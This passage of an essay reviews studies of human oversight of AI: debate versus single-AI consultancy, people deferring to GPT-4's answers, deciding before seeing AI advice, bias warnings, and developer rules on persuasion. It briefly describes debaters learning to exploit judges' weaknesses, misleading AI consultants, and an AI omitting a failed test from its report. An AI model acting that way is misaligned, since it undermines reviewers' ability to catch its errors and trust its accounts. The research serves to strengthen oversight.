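Consultancy is easy for debate to outperform because the AI consultant is wrong half the time. Real AI systems usually answer people's questions correctly, and when they do, believing them works well. In the COVID-19 figures, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. As a rough estimate, if people responded the same way to a consultant that was right more often, consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. Above that, a single AI adviser would produce more accurate verdicts overall than debate.

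Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report in *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which an oversight method beat this kind of adviser. They ran their own test with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers first estimated which answer was right, then read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

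GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so the people who checked its answers would have been right just as often by accepting every one. They were right 74% of the time, and those with the extra research questions were right 73% of the time.

Participants also became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. One explained that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged only 39% of its research questions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. The research was still of some use, since participants moved less toward GPT-4's wrong answers than toward its right ones.

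However, overall accuracy is an incomplete measure of a check, because a reviewer who accepts everything from an AI that is right 95% of the time will be 95% accurate but catch no errors. When the consultant in the COVID-19 experiment was wrong, judges ended up with the wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 30% after a debate. Debate may therefore be worth using where errors are rare but serious, even if it makes some correct answers look doubtful.

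Earlier tests of debate had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Longer debates helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. This is fairly encouraging for reviewing an AI's work, since the AI will often know things about it that the reviewer doesn't.

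AI systems may also learn to exploit judges' mistakes. If judges tend to side with whoever speaks last, for example, a debater trained on their verdicts could learn to save a misleading claim for the end. Carro and colleagues cite a training experiment in which debaters learned to exploit an AI judge, although the judge's accuracy on mathematical problems improved. In another, debate training made models less likely to earn high ratings without doing the task properly. In the two experiments with human judges, the debaters were instructed to argue for a side but were not trained against those judges, so the results do not show how well people would resist a debater that had learned their weaknesses.

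### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Many organisations show people the machine's answer before they make their own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its estimate and then confirm or change it. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. This is a reason to test whether seeing the estimate first affects their decisions, but it does not prove that officials defer too much, because the system may be right about most of the prisoners it does not class as high risk.

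In their first experiment, Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness testimony, with help from a supposed AI. The AI's verdict matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Some people gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's, and others gave theirs afterwards.

In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's mistake. But most of this advantage disappeared once the first group also saw the AI's verdict and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43.2% of them chose the right verdict, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the AI's verdict first, a difference that could be due to chance.

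Only 25 of the 150 people gave the same mistaken verdict as the AI when they confirmed or changed their own. Many others apparently settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, halfway between the AI's verdict and the one the witnesses supported. A wrong AI can therefore make a reviewer doubt a clear case without fully persuading her.

Judging first protects a person's initial verdict from the AI's mistakes, but it also means making that verdict without the AI's help when the AI is right. In the first two cases, 63.2% of people who had seen the AI's correct verdicts judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen them.

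A better test is whether people's final verdicts improve. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) measured this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was that the pupil was not engaged and the teacher should call on pupils at random.

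Two groups saw 12 recommendations that GPT-4 had drafted and Yan had edited, six good and six misleading. One group recorded a choice before seeing the advice, and the other saw the advice first. Both groups could revise their choice at the end. The table shows how often the final plan and reason both matched the experts' answer.

| AI's advice | Decided before seeing it | Saw it before deciding |
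|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice protected trainees much better from misleading advice. Those who decided first copied it completely 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who saw the advice first. With misleading advice, those who decided first did about as well as trainees who had no AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse.

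Deciding first did not clearly lower accuracy when the advice was good, but by a rough calculation the plausible range runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 12. People who decided first both worked out their own answer and saw the advice later, so the experiment shows that the whole procedure works but cannot separate the effects of its two parts. The right answers came from a panel of experts, whose judgement other teachers might dispute.

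Recording an early verdict seems to protect good verdicts more than bad ones. In Yan's experiment, good advice changed a wrong first choice into a right one in 19.5% of the cases where people received it, which implies that it corrected at least a third of the wrong first choices. Misleading advice changed a right first choice into a wrong one in 10.3% of cases, or roughly a sixth of the right first choices if it seldom helped anyone. So people who had written down an answer still learned from the AI, and did so more often than it misled them.

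How well this works probably depends on whether people are confident for good reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a reasoning problem differed from an AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 35.9% when they were most sure. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right. The study had only 27 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that people who are confident in their first answer are less likely to accept a correction, even when that answer is wrong.

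The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers also gave an estimate first, and they still became more confident in its mistakes. They knew little about surgery or Lojban, so they had little reason to defend their first estimates. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that a first verdict also does little good if the reviewer can quietly replace it. An organisation could keep both verdicts and ask a second reviewer to look whenever the first reviewer changes her mind after reading the AI's explanation. This would take less work than reviewing everything twice, and it wouldn't make her defend her first verdict, as a public commitment might.

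### Warning people about the AI

A warning is cheaper than a second AI or a second reviewer, but its effect seems to depend on its content. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. A warning about political bias had a clearer effect.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether rent control is beneficial or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view for three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

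Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning. That warning reduced the effect by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. With it, 22.1% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4% without a warning. A milder warning about the same bias worked almost as well. Both reduced persuasion more than a general message that AI models can be biased, which didn't name a side.

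People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, as theories of motivated reasoning predict when people think an opponent is trying to persuade them. ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so by that standard the warning left people less accurate, even though it made them more critical, as some would want reviewers to be.

A general warning does not help people identify which of an AI's arguments are wrong. Suppose an AI would normally persuade a reviewer to approve 50 of 100 safe pieces of code and 45 of 100 flawed ones. If a warning cut both figures by 28%, she would approve 36 safe pieces and about 32 flawed ones. She would let through fewer flawed pieces, but about 53% of the code she approved would be safe with or without the warning.

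A warning would help a human judge more if it specified when to be suspicious. For example, it could state that a model often makes mistakes when it describes test results but rarely when it explains what a function does. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers knew only that it was sometimes wrong, and that did not protect them.

### Limits on what the AI may do

Developers can also restrict the AI rather than rely on the reviewer to resist it. In the conspiracy experiments, the accuracy rule, unlike a general warning, weakened false arguments much more than true ones.

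Making the AI write shorter and slower replies removed its lead over expert human persuaders. But that contest measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they moved toward the truth, so shorter replies might weaken good explanations as much as bad ones. Short replies do not seem to prevent a useful debate, since people's judgements still improved when Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words.

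Some developers also set rules about how their models may persuade people. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from steering users toward an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows them to change people's minds with evidence and sound argument but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also forbids creating false impressions with technically true statements.

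The ban on psychological manipulation in these rules would probably have done little to protect the judges in the COVID-19 experiment. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasive tactics in each session. Consultants rarely told stories, built rapport or appealed to empathy, whether they were defending the right answer or the wrong one. Their most common tactic was to present conflicting evidence, which the models found in 43 to 48% of cases when the consultant was wrong and 52 to 56% when it was right. A reviewer could therefore see an argument that looks fair and factual and still reach the wrong verdict.

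The rules against hiding facts and misleading emphasis address this problem more directly, but a reviewer cannot easily tell whether an AI has followed them. If the AI doesn't mention a test that its code failed, a second AI with access to the same records could point this out, and the reviewer could then run the test herself.
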